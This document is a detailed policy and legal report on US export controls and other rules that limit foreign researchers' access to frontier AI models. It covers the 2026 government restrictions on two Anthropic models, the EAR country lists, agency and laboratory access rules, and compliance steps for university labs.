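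Section 744.22(b) lets BIS require a licence for any item under the EAR when there is an unacceptable risk that it will end up with a military intelligence service in a listed country, such as China or Russia. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for seeing such a risk. But it found no precedent for using this section to require a licence for every foreign person in the world.

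The government's best defence of the worldwide requirement is that the section covers diversion as well as direct sales. A Chinese intelligence officer could use an account in Germany, so a licence requirement for China alone would be easy to evade. This argument is somewhat persuasive for anonymous customers abroad, but it does much less to explain why a French engineer in Anthropic's San Francisco office needed a licence when an American who might be just as willing to share a password did not.

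Lawyers also questioned whether the EAR applied to the models. The EAR defines technology as information necessary for the development, production or use of an item, and Mayer Brown pointed out that Lutnick had not named any item for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was necessary. The definition lists "models" among the forms technology can take, but the word has been there since at least 1996, well before AI models of this kind existed. The letter also treated remote use of a model as an export, contrary to BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that were still on the agency's website.

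The Harvard Law Review essay suggested another defence for Anthropic, that the EAR do not cover widely available software. This defence looks weak because, although hundreds of millions of people could send questions to Fable 5, none could download it or pass it on, which is what publication means under the EAR. The essay was more persuasive on whether another law could have supported the order. The Treasury's sanctions power covers some services, including cloud services under the sanctions on Russia, but the statute behind it protects "informational materials". The government would have had to explain why a model's answers do not qualify.

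Mayer Brown thought BIS might want only to limit what these two models could do in a cyberattack, not to control AI models in general. If so, it suggested, BIS could publish technical thresholds in a temporary control category, 0Y521, so that all developers would know when they needed a licence.

### Questions from Congress

On June 18, House Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin sent Lutnick a letter with 12 questions and requested answers by June 26 (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether the department had followed the consultation and notice process in section 4817, and what facts supported the finding about military intelligence. They also asked whether other models, including ones with downloadable weights, had the same abilities, and whether the department had judged them by the same standard. Other questions covered whether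 Anthropic had received a chance to fix the problem, what it would have to do to regain access, and whether other developers would get similar letters.

Kessler testified in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, because is-informed letters do not require approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. His testimony explains ordinary practice for such letters but does not settle the members' question about the process attached to section 4817.

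### The letters of June 26 and June 30

On June 26 Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's co-founder and chief compute officer, that the company had made significant progress on the risks. Under the new terms, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex to the letter, to those organisations' foreign employees or to its own foreign employees. Semafor reported that the annex covered more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, and he did not lift the restriction on Fable 5.

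The table shows what the letters required for people working in the United States. Anthropic's decision to turn the models off affected more people than those requirements did.

| Person | Mythos 5, June 12 to 26 | Mythos 5, June 26 to 30 | Fable 5, June 12 to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| French engineer at Anthropic, on a work visa | Licence needed | No licence needed | Licence needed |
| Chinese engineer at a listed company, on a work visa | Licence needed | No licence needed | Licence needed |
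| French academic at an unlisted university, on a visa | Licence needed | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Chinese citizen with a green card | No licence needed | No licence needed | No licence needed |

For four days, a foreign employee of Anthropic could therefore use Mythos 5 without a licence but needed one for Fable 5, the version with more safeguards. This makes some sense if the main concern was who the users were, since the government knew the listed organisations and Fable 5 was a product for the general public. It makes little sense for Anthropic's own staff, who were the same people whichever model they used.

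The June 26 letter also made foreign persons' access depend on their employer, whereas the June 12 letter had based the restriction only on whether someone was a foreign person. A Chinese citizen at a listed company could now use Mythos 5, while a Canadian at an unlisted one could not. This resembles the AI Diffusion Rule's exemption for staff, which depended on where the employer had its headquarters, except that here officials chose the employers one by one.

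On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he based the decision on a new BIS evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that Anthropic had agreed to look actively for security risks, address them and cooperate with the government. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1.

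Anthropic added filters that block more cybersecurity tasks and warned that some ordinary coding and debugging requests would temporarily go to Opus 4.8. It also promised the government access to models before release, information about bypasses and misuse, and resources for joint research. None of these measures involved checking users' nationality, although the original restriction was based on nationality. That suggests officials used a rule about foreigners mainly because it was the quickest legal way to get a product off the market.

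### The lawsuit by Legion LegalTech

The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reported that Legion, which makes litigation technology, sued the government in federal court in Washington on June 23, while the models were offline. Legion had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. It asked the judge to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction against its enforcement.

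Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion also argued that the model and its answers were informational materials. That argument was harder to make because the emergency powers act is the one that explicitly protects such materials, and Lutnick had relied on the export control act. Legion's claim that remote access is not an export was stronger because BIS's own opinions supported it.

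The court never ruled on the government's claim that giving someone access to a model can be an export. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from the law firm that represented Legion, says that the case was dismissed after access to the models returned. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said it had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

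### The executive order and the release of GPT-5.6

On June 2, ten days before the letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary system for reviewing frontier models. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order requires national security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities and to design a framework through which developers can ask whether an unreleased model counts as a "covered frontier model". A developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early.

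The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing or preclearance. A separate Just Security analysis explained that it could not lawfully have done so without a new statute or an existing one, and the order did not invoke an existing one. Export control law still gave the government a way to compel a company. At the July hearing, a member of Congress asked Kessler what would make the next developer cooperate. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

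OpenAI had already limited the release of its new model GPT-5.6, offering it on June 26 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company said it limited the release at the government's request and described the limit as short-term. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an August article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, cites an Axios report that the administration approved a broad release on July 8.

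The think tank argues that these steps amount to a licensing system that is voluntary in name only. Kessler's remark supports that reading, and so does the timing, since OpenAI accepted the limit two weeks after Anthropic lost its models. But OpenAI received a request, while Anthropic received an order with criminal penalties, and no public evidence shows what officials would have done if OpenAI had refused. The GPT-5.6 limit also restricted access to selected partners rather than excluding foreign nationals.

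Outsiders cannot check how the framework treats foreign researchers, because the government has not published it. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) noted in July that the procedures, standards and definitions were not yet public. Conner wrote for the Center for American Progress that the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to release it. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) found it still unpublished on October 13. The unknowns Conner lists include which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

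### Plans for foreign employees

Before the letter to Anthropic, administration officials had reportedly floated barring foreign employees at US AI companies from frontier models, but industry objections kept the idea out of the June executive order. Just Security attributes this account to the technology news outlet The Information, adds no evidence of its own, and does not say how far the proposal got. If the report is right, the June 12 letter imposed on one company, for two models, a restriction that the industry had just persuaded the White House not to impose on all US AI companies.

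National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), issued in June a week before the letter, directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies secure their most advanced models. This help could include vetting personnel, which would make little sense if the government meant to exclude all foreign staff.

The withdrawal on June 30 applied only to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so BIS could send a similar letter about a later model or to another company. It could also do so without public notice. The June letter became known because Anthropic announced it and journalists obtained copies, and the public might not learn of a letter to a company that complied quietly. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported on October 2 that Anthropic warns investors in the prospectus for its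 planned stock market listing that government actions could reduce its revenue and disrupt its business.

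## Which country lists restrict a researcher, and what do they look at?

The US has several lists of countries whose researchers face restrictions. The export rules use more than one, and the Justice Department, research funders and national laboratories add their own. AI companies also decide which countries they serve. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea appear on most of these lists. The rules differ more in the criteria they apply to a person. Some depend on citizenship, while others depend on where the person lives, who employs them or who owns the employer. A Chinese citizen in Boston can therefore face restrictions that don't apply to a British citizen in Beijing, and vice versa.

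### The country groups in the export rules

The EAR sort countries into groups, and a country can belong to several. Learn Export Compliance's *Understanding the Difference Between the Various Country Lists in the EAR* explains that exporters mainly use the groups to check whether a licence exception applies. Some controls on particular customers and uses also refer to the groups.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* lists the country groups. Group A contains members of international control agreements, and group B contains many countries, including Canada, Britain and India but not China. Group D contains countries that raise concerns about national security (D:1), nuclear weapons (D:2), chemical and biological weapons (D:3) or missiles (D:4), and countries under a US arms embargo (D:5). Group E contains Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria, because of support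 for terrorism or a US embargo.

Being in group D does not mean a country faces a general ban. Israel and Taiwan are in it because of particular weapons concerns, and neither is in D:1 or D:5. Russia is in all five subgroups, and China is in several, including D:1 and D:5. Iran is in D:5 and group E but not D:1, so rules that exclude D:1 countries usually name group E as well.

One licence exception lets a company share certain technology controlled only for national security reasons with nationals of group B countries, if the recipient promises in writing not to pass it to nationals of D:1 or E:1 countries. A Canadian engineer can qualify, but a Chinese colleague cannot.

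The same groups can apply to companies, as D:5 does in the November 2026 rule on remote computing power. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States. None of the five is in group D. BIS chose them because it feared buyers there would pass chips on, so a university in Singapore may need a licence because of what other buyers might do.

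### The ITAR policy of denial

Group D:5 copies a State Department list in section 126.1 of the ITAR. If the two differ, the State Department's list prevails. The department's policy is to refuse licences for countries such as China, Iran and North Korea, but it allows exceptions for some others, such as Iraq and Libya.

The policy also applies to people because of citizenships they have given up, as with the Chinese-born Canadian engineer in the earlier example. It does not affect most AI researchers, because general-purpose models are not on the weapons list. It mainly affects those who build military systems or test models for weapons knowledge.

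### The Entity List

The Entity List names organisations and some individuals. Under *Title 15* of the Code of Federal Regulations, they cannot receive the items subject to the EAR that their entries specify without a licence, and almost no licence exceptions apply. Many entries cover everything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items, which usually need no licence. A listed university may therefore need a licence to receive an ordinary laboratory instrument or a file of unpublished model weights.

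The Chinese universities on the list include Beihang University, Harbin Institute of Technology and Northwestern Polytechnical University, which have close ties to China's defence industry. Most Chinese universities are not on it. In 2025 BIS also added the AI company Zhipu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute that publishes open models.

The list applies to the organisation that receives the item, so a person's nationality does not matter by itself. Sending unpublished weights to a British professor at Beihang counts as sending them to Beihang. A Beihang graduate who now studies in Ohio and has no remaining role at the university does not count as part of it, although the deemed-export rule still treats her as Chinese.

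The list allows a US researcher to talk to a colleague at a listed university, read their papers and send them published work. It also doesn't restrict what Americans receive. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reported in August 2026 that the Commerce Department had considered using the list against Chinese AI models, which Axios said would effectively cut off US access without a licence. That effect would have to be indirect, since downloading published Chinese weights is not an export.

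BIS has also tried to add an ownership test. Its Affiliates Rule, published in September 2025, would automatically apply the same restrictions to any organisation at least 50 percent owned by one or more listed entities, counting their shares together (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). A start-up half-owned by a listed university would then need the same licences as the university, even if it worked in another country and employed no Chinese citizens.

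The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the rule for a year from November 10, 2025. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to January 10, 2027. Until then, a university that sends software to such a start-up only has to check whether the start-up itself is listed, but it still cannot use the start-up to supply the parent.

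### The Justice Department's data-security rule

A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 restricts the transfer of Americans' sensitive data. It names China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela as countries of concern. The rule covers data such as genomes, fingerprints, precise locations, and health and financial records. It applies once a dataset includes enough people, for example more than 100 for genomes or more than 10,000 for health records.

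The rule limits dealings with "covered persons". These include companies that are based in a country of concern or at least half-owned from there, foreign people who work for those companies or for the government of a country of concern, and foreign people who live mainly in one. Anyone in the United States counts as a US person, whatever their citizenship, unless the department has specifically named them as a covered person.

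This is nearly the reverse of the deemed-export rule. A Chinese doctoral student in Michigan is not a covered person, so her professor may give her a large set of health records under this rule. A British lecturer who lives in Shanghai and works for a Chinese university is a covered person. A Chinese citizen in London is not, unless she works for a covered organisation.

The rule can apply to AI models that memorise data, though it does not control models as such. In one of its examples, a company breaks the rule by knowingly selling covered persons access to a chatbot that can reproduce the health data used to train it. A researcher who fine-tunes a model on patient records therefore has to think about who will use the model, even if every record stays on a US server.

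### What the research funders changed

The Justice Department's rule exempts work done under federal grants, so funding agencies set their own limits. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, keeps databases of genetic and health information that scientists must apply to use. According to NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), institutions in the same six countries have been ineligible for access since April 4, 2025. The restriction depends on the institution's location, so a Chinese citizen at a British university can still apply through that university.

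In December, NIH (2025) proposed revising its genomic data policy to remove overlaps with this and other recent directives. It had already extended the restrictions to physical samples. According to UCSF's staff guide, *NIH Policy on Enhancing Security Measures for Human Biospecimens (NOT-OD-25-160)*, the agency has prohibited sharing samples from US persons with institutions or parties in countries of concern since October 24, 2025, with narrow exceptions.

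Since January 25, 2026, according to a grants notice from Health Research, NIH has also barred anyone who is currently party to a malign foreign talent recruitment programme from being a senior or key person on its grants. Such programmes, usually run by a country of concern, pay researchers abroad on terms that may require them to hand over work or hide the arrangement. Eligibility under this rule depends on the contract, whatever the researcher's nationality.

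In 2025 NIH also stopped letting grant recipients pass part of their money to foreign partners through subawards. Fierce Biotech's *NIH tightens reins on subawards, ending the process for foreign recipients* links the change to a finding of weak oversight by Congress's audit office. The change applied to every foreign country, so partners in Toronto and Oxford lost subawards along with partners in Beijing. NIH (2026) reports that it began using a new type of award for international projects this year. The new award gives the agency a more direct view of the foreign partners' money.

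The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much US university research in computer science, plans to restrict researchers based on their employers. In July 2026, NSF's *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities* announced a ban on using its money for research with organisations on US restricted-party lists or with their employees. Senior researchers on a grant would not be allowed to hold a post at such an organisation or take its research funding during the grant, and they would have to certify this when they apply.

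The NSF plan goes further than export law. Two professors who work only with published models and data can collaborate without an export licence, even if one of them works for a listed university. The plan would bar that collaboration on NSF projects. Citizenship would make no difference, so the plan would exclude a French postdoc at a restricted institute but not a Chinese postdoc at an unrestricted university.

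NSF intends to start the ban in fiscal year 2027, along with its new grant guidance. On December 4, *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* (McKenzie, 2026) described the current proposal as a weaker version of earlier plans. Research organisations still warn that it could make compliance harder for universities and discourage collaborations that benefit the United States.

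### Access to NIST

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory for measurement science, is the parent of CAISI, the centre that tests frontier models. In early 2026, NIST managers told staff about new limits on foreign researchers but did not publish them. Physics Today's *NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens* (2026) reported a three-year maximum stay that would include time already spent there.

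Boulder Reporting Lab's *At Boulder's NIST, three-year cap on international researchers sparks fears* (2026) reported that graduate students and postdocs would be limited to two years, with a possible third. The acting director would personally approve every agreement, according to its sources. Reviews would follow a ranking of countries, starting with people from China, Russia, Venezuela and Iran. A doctoral project at the laboratory takes five to seven years, so the limit would have stopped students from every foreign country before they finished.

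On March 6 the acting director, Craig Burkhardt, emailed staff that there was "no explicit ban on foreign national research associates from any country" and no required time limit. He added that NIST was still reviewing its security rules. Boulder Reporting Lab (2026) found that managers had stopped changing contracts but had not restored those already shortened. NIST also has a 2025 matrix for judging research risks, which, according to Boulder Reporting Lab, considers a person's affiliations with universities or military bodies in countries of concern. The matrix can therefore apply to an American with a visiting post in China, whom a limit on foreign researchers would not cover.

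### Access to the Energy Department's laboratories

The Energy Department runs 17 national laboratories, which have some of the world's largest scientific computers and are building an AI platform for science called the Genesis Mission. The department's order *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program*, approved on March 31, 2026, limits each approval to two years if the foreign national comes from a country on its sensitive list, works on a sensitive subject, or works in a more secure area. Other approvals can last four years.

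People from "countries of risk", which include China, need an enhanced review if they want to work in a field that the department's risk matrix marks as restricted. The laboratory must explain how the visit benefits the United States, counterintelligence officers vet the person, and an under secretary or a delegate decides. The request cannot proceed without the local federal office's support. Visiting scientists who use certain shared research facilities under a user agreement do not need the matrix review.

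The Secretary, the Deputy Secretary or an under secretary must approve a first visit by a national of a state sponsor of terrorism, such as Iran, unless the person is a US permanent resident. The order treats permanent residents as foreign nationals, so a green card removes the need for a deemed-export licence but not for review under the order. Dual citizens are exempt only if one of their citizenships is American. If a person has ties to several countries, the rules for the most restricted one apply.

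A separate section of the U.S. Code, *Restrictions on access to national security laboratories by foreign visitors*, bars citizens and agents of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public areas of the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia and of certain nuclear production and naval propulsion sites. The ban took effect on April 15, 2025. The Department of Energy can waive it only after certifying to Congress that the visit serves national security, but the law lets the department admit US permanent residents. The department's order describes the ban as absolute apart from the waiver and does not repeat the exception for permanent residents, which may make laboratories reluctant to admit them.

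Some legislators want to extend the ban. MeriTalk reported in January 2026 that Senator Tom Cotton and 11 other Republicans had asked the department to keep China from getting information about AI and energy through the Genesis Mission. In a June letter, Cotton and Senator Mike Lee cited department figures for the 2025 fiscal year: about 1,900 short visits by Chinese nationals, 1,300 long research assignments and 2,100 people formally employed (U.S. Senate, 2026).

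Those figures show the scale of access but not how much information anyone stole, and the letter cites no particular case. Its main argument is that Chinese law obliges every citizen to help the intelligence services on demand, wherever they live. If so, a citizenship test at least targets the right people. But the argument would apply equally to Chinese citizens with green cards, whom the department can admit under the weapons-laboratory law.

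In August, Rep. Pat Harrigan's office (2026) publicised the GATE Act, a bill to bar Chinese, Russian, Iranian, North Korean and Cuban nationals from all 17 laboratories unless the department and the FBI clear them. The *GATE Act of 2025* (Rep. Pat Harrigan's office, 2026) defines the people it covers by nationality and does not limit the bar to a list of sensitive subjects. If it passed, a Chinese climate scientist and a Chinese chip designer would both need clearance.

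### What the AI companies ask

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a list of countries and territories where people may use their services. The places that neither company supports include mainland China, Hong Kong, Russia, Iran and North Korea. These company decisions go beyond what export law requires under BIS's advisory opinions. In 2024 OpenAI began blocking API connections from unsupported places.

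These lists restrict access by the user's location, so a Chinese citizen at a US or British university can open an account, but an American on sabbatical in Beijing is not supposed to use one there. OpenAI added something closer to a nationality test in April 2025, when it began asking organisations to verify themselves before using some advanced models through the API. The person who verifies needs an identity document from a supported country, so a Chinese passport does not qualify, though a document issued by the country where the researcher now lives should.

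Anthropic added an ownership test in September 2025. It said it would not serve organisations controlled from unsupported places, wherever they operate, such as those more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there. It argued that such owners could face legal pressure to share data with intelligence services, and could use its models to build competing ones.

Under Anthropic's rule, a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company cannot be a customer, even if all its engineers are Singaporean. The rule does not affect a Chinese engineer at a German company. It is harder to apply to universities, since most have no shareholders. Peking University opened a business school campus near Oxford in 2018. A test based on location would treat the campus as British, but Anthropic's rule covers control as well as ownership, so it could exclude the campus and any British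 academics who work there.

The companies' programmes for outside researchers mostly have the same limits. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program gives free API credit, and in 2025 the company invited applications from countries its API supports. Anthropic offers similar credit to safety researchers, who need an account and so must be somewhere the company serves. As the companies described them in 2025, neither programme required US citizenship.

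In 2025, the Anthropic Fellows Program, which pays people to do safety research with company mentors, required fellows to have permission to work in the United States, Britain or Canada and to live in one of those countries during the programme. A Chinese citizen with a British work visa could qualify, but a French citizen living in Paris would first need permission to work in one of the three countries. The condition seems to have more to do with work permits than with security, but it still excludes some researchers from countries that no US list treats as a threat.

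### Five researchers under the same rules

The table compares five people. The two Chinese citizens on visas have no other nationality, and the US permanent resident still has a Chinese passport. The British citizen lives in China, and the Iranian citizen is in Canada on a temporary study permit. The export-rule entries cover unpublished, controlled technology, and none of these rules stops anyone from reading a published paper.

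| Rule | Chinese citizen at a US university | Chinese-born US permanent resident | Chinese citizen at a British university | British citizen at a Chinese university | Iranian citizen in Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAR country groups | Rules for China | No licence needed in the US | Rules for China | Rules for China, because he is there | Rules for Iran |
| Entity List | No effect | No effect | No effect | Licence needed if his university is listed | No effect |
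| ITAR policy of denial | Applies | Does not apply in the US | Applies | Applies, because he is in China | Applies |
| Justice Department data rule | No effect | No effect | No effect | Covered person | No effect |
| NIH restricted databases | May apply through the university | May apply through a US employer | May apply through the university | No access | May apply through a Canadian institution |
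| NSF's planned ban | No effect | No effect | No effect | Applies if his university is on a restricted list | No effect |
| Energy Department, other laboratories | Two-year limit; extra review in restricted fields | Two-year limit; extra review in restricted fields | Two-year limit; extra review in restricted fields | Probably the rules for China, through his affiliation | Two-year limit; senior approval for a first visit |
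| Energy Department, weapons laboratories | Closed without a waiver | Department may admit | Closed without a waiver | Ban does not apply unless he is an agent of China | Closed without a waiver |
| OpenAI and Anthropic accounts | Available | Available | Available | Not available | Available |

The British citizen faces the most rules, although he is the only one of the five whose nationality none of the US agencies treats as a concern. Data rules, funders and companies restrict him because of where he lives and works. This makes sense if the worry is that a Chinese institution will obtain whatever he receives. It makes less sense when he uses a model account to test safety methods he intends to publish, but the companies' country lists apply equally in both cases.

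By contrast, the export rules treat the Iranian citizen as Iranian even if she left Iran because of its government. The broader US embargo on Iran, which the Treasury Department runs, mostly depends on where people ordinarily live, so it would not normally treat a student settled in Canada as being in Iran. A Canadian university could give her an ordinary account with a US AI company but still need a US licence to show her unpublished chip designs from an American partner.

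If she became a Canadian permanent resident, she would count as Canadian under the EAR, and her partner could share most listed technology with her. She would still also count as Iranian under the ITAR, and the weapons laboratories would remain closed to her because she would still be an Iranian citizen. If the British citizen took a job in Manchester and gave up his Chinese post, most of the restrictions on him would end when he moved, even if he kept working with the same colleagues.

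## What must a university lab with foreign staff do?

Most US university labs can do AI research with foreign students and staff without an export licence. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) do not cover published information or the results of research that scientists intend to publish, and most academic work on AI is one or the other. A lab has to take more care when it accepts unpublished material from an AI company, lets a sponsor decide what it may publish, or asks a model for help with weapons.

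### Why most university research needs no licence

Under section 734.7 of the Bureau of Industry and Security regulations, a manuscript, dataset or algorithm counts as published once its author submits it to co-authors, journal editors, reviewers, conference organisers or researchers doing fundamental research, as long as the author intends it to become public if accepted. A professor in Ohio can therefore send a draft paper to a co-author in Beijing without a licence.

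Section 734.8 excludes the results of fundamental research, which it defines as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which they have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions. The exclusion applies while the work is still going on, so if a lab is training a language model that it intends to release, a doctoral student from China can work on the code and the partly trained weights. If the lab plans to publish a paper but keep the weights to itself, the exclusion covers the contents of the paper but not the weights.

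The definition does not mention universities, so a company's research can qualify too, but AI companies keep many of their best methods secret. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, a "large segment of academic research" qualifies. Stony Brook University's guide for researchers, *Deemed Exports*, says that most of the university's research involves no deemed exports.

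The policy behind the exclusion dates from September 1985, when President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). Scientists had worried that Cold War efforts to keep technology from adversaries would also restrict open research. Under the new policy, the products of fundamental research were to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", according to a statement kept by the Reagan Library (1985). If national security required control over federally funded research, the government was to classify it.

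NSDD-189 protects less than its reputation suggests. It concerns federally funded research and allows restrictions under "applicable U.S. statutes", which include the export control laws. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, described academics' relief but warned that the directive and its cover memorandum contained a loophole. Section 734.8 defines fundamental research similarly and protects a university lab more reliably because it is a binding regulation, although the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could amend it.

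### When the protection fails

The exclusion covers the technology and software a project produces, but not everything the researchers use. Under a note to section 734.8, the exclusion does not apply to controlled technology or software released to researchers so that they can do fundamental research. If an AI company gives a lab unpublished weights or a secret training method, that material remains subject to the EAR even if the lab publishes everything it learns from it.

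A lab that signs a secrecy agreement can keep the exclusion for its own results if the sponsor may only check drafts for confidential information it supplied or briefly delay publication to protect a patent. If the sponsor can block a paper for other reasons, such as findings that embarrass it, the researchers are no longer free to publish, and the results lose the exclusion until the restriction expires or the sponsor removes it.

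Limits on who may join the team have the same effect. Berkeley Lab's *Fundamental Research Exclusion* lists citizenship-based restrictions among the conditions a project must not accept. A company that asks for a team of only US citizens as a precaution could therefore bring the project's results under the EAR.

Safety researchers can also lose the exclusion by deciding to restrict a result. If a lab discovers a way around a model's safeguards and decides to keep it secret so that criminals cannot use it, the EAR then apply to that result. The lab can avoid this by voluntarily sending the work to the US government for review before publication. Under another note to section 734.8, the research still counts as intended for publication if the researchers release it in line with that review.

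Work that calls for weapons-related answers is the most serious exception. A lab that tests whether a model can help design a weapon may receive unpublished technical data, and it will often have good reasons not to publish that data. Some of it may fall under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which set a policy of denying licences for China. Just Security suggests that AI companies may have to exclude some employees from such tests while letting them keep general access to the model. The same division would make sense in a university. A Chinese student could, for example, study how a model represents grammar but not join tests that try to elicit missile designs.

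A lab that loses the exclusion must check the control list, the person's country and the intended use, as a company would. It often won't need a licence, because no entry on the list covers general methods for training language models.

### The conviction of J. Reece Roth

J. Reece Roth, an emeritus professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee, went to prison for sharing controlled research with his students. Through a small company called Atmospheric Glow Technologies, he worked on an Air Force project to control the flight of military drones with plasma, an electrically charged gas. Roth gave a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student access to technical data from the project, and in 2006 took project documents on a trip to China.

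In September 2008 a federal jury convicted Roth of conspiracy, wire fraud and illegal exports under the Arms Export Control Act, the law behind the ITAR. The judge sentenced him to four years in prison. The university's export control officer had warned him that the work was controlled. On appeal, Roth argued that the government had to prove he knew the data were on the munitions list. In *United States v. Roth* (2011), the Sixth Circuit upheld the conviction and held that he needed to know only that his conduct was unlawful.

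The case shows that a professor can be personally liable for what happens in an ordinary university lab, and that ignoring the export office is dangerous. The closest parallel in AI would be a professor who, after a warning, gives foreign students unpublished data from a military AI contract or weapons designs that a model produced.

The Roth case gives much less guidance on an AI lab that shares a company's unpublished weights with a foreign student. Roth's data came from a weapons project and fell under the ITAR, whereas most weights are not on any control list. A researcher who reasonably believes that no licence is needed lacks the knowledge of wrongdoing that the jury found in Roth's case. The case also does not settle whether a model's answer counts as technical data when nobody knew in advance what the model would write.

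### A worked case: what the company sends

Suppose that in December 2026 an AI company offers a US university lab the unpublished weights of one of its models. The lab does interpretability research, which examines a model's internal calculations to find out why it gives the answers it does. The team includes a doctoral student from China on a student visa and a postdoc from India on a work visa. Neither is a citizen or permanent resident of any other country.

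The university's export office first needs a classification for everything in the package. The weights are EAR99 because no entry covers them. The company may also send training code, training notes, and documentation for the chips that run the model. An entry such as 3E001 could cover unpublished details of the chips. If the lab does not need the chip documentation, the easiest solution is to ask the company to leave it out.

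The office should also ask whether the company has received an is-informed letter about the model. The letter would not name the university, but the company would probably require the university to follow it, and a university that knew about the letter would take a legal risk by ignoring it.

If a classification is unclear, the university or the company can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for an official one. According to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*, BIS took an average of 201 days to answer such requests, more than five times as long as it took to process a licence application. The lab will usually rely on the company's own classification, and should get it in writing.

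### Checking the researchers and the contract

The export office then checks each team member's status. The student and the postdoc are both foreign persons, so a release to her counts as an export to China and a release to him as an export to India. The office checks both names against the government's restricted-party lists and asks whether either still has a post at a listed organisation, because a release to that person could then count as a release to the organisation. The office should ask everyone who will have access the same questions, because discrimination law limits what an employer may ask.

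In this case, neither researcher has such ties and the research has no military use, so both can work with the EAR99 weights without a licence.

The lab cannot use the publication exclusion for the weights, because the company is keeping them secret. The answer might be different if the company sent the lab an early copy of a model it was about to release openly. Section 734.7 covers some submissions to researchers before publication, including algorithms and other representations of knowledge, but BIS has not made clear whether this includes weights.

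The lab can still protect its findings through the contract. It should let the company briefly review papers for confidential company information, but not give it a general right to stop a paper. It should also refuse any clause that limits the team by citizenship. If the company insists on a veto, the project may still be legal, but the lab would have to classify its results under export control rules before discussing them with the student and the postdoc.

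### Weights or remote access

An ordinary account with an AI company gives researchers only the model's answers, which is too little for most interpretability research. They need to see the numbers the model calculates while producing an answer, and often to change them and watch what happens. The company could send the lab the model's weights so that the lab can do this on its own computers, or it could run the lab's experiments on company servers and return the internal numbers.

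Running the experiments at the company should avoid most licence questions about the weights, as long as BIS follows its advisory opinions on remote access rather than its June 2026 letter. Those opinions did not address a service that returns a model's internal calculations, which might reveal something about an unpublished design.

The weights in this case need no licence, so export law gives the lab little reason to prefer either remote access or its own copy of the weights. Remote access spares the university from guarding valuable files, but it lets the company see every experiment and withdraw access at any time. A lab that wants to check the company's safety claims independently has a good reason to ask for the weights.

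### The technology control plan

If the lab takes the weights, it should write a technology control plan, which sets out who may access the material and how the lab keeps others out. The EAR do not require a plan for every EAR99 file, but the company will probably ask for one in the contract, and BIS expects one when an employer applies for a deemed-export licence. Just Security lists six elements that BIS looks for, and the table applies them to this lab.

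| Element | What the lab could do |
|---|---|
| Management commitment | A senior university official signs the plan and names the person in charge of it |
| Physical security | The university keeps the server in a locked room that only approved staff can enter |
| Information security | Each researcher has a personal account; the system blocks copying of the weights and logs their use |
| Personnel screening | The export office records each person's status and checks the restricted-party lists |
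| Training | Team members learn what they may discuss with visitors and what they may take abroad |
| Self-evaluation | The export office regularly compares the logs with the list of approved people and corrects mistakes |

Just Security recommends logging a model's inputs and outputs, because a model can produce new controlled information in its answers, which a log of opened files would not capture. These logs also give an employer the records it needs if it has to report a violation. Academics may dislike the logging because it will also record their unfinished ideas, so the plan should limit who can read the logs.

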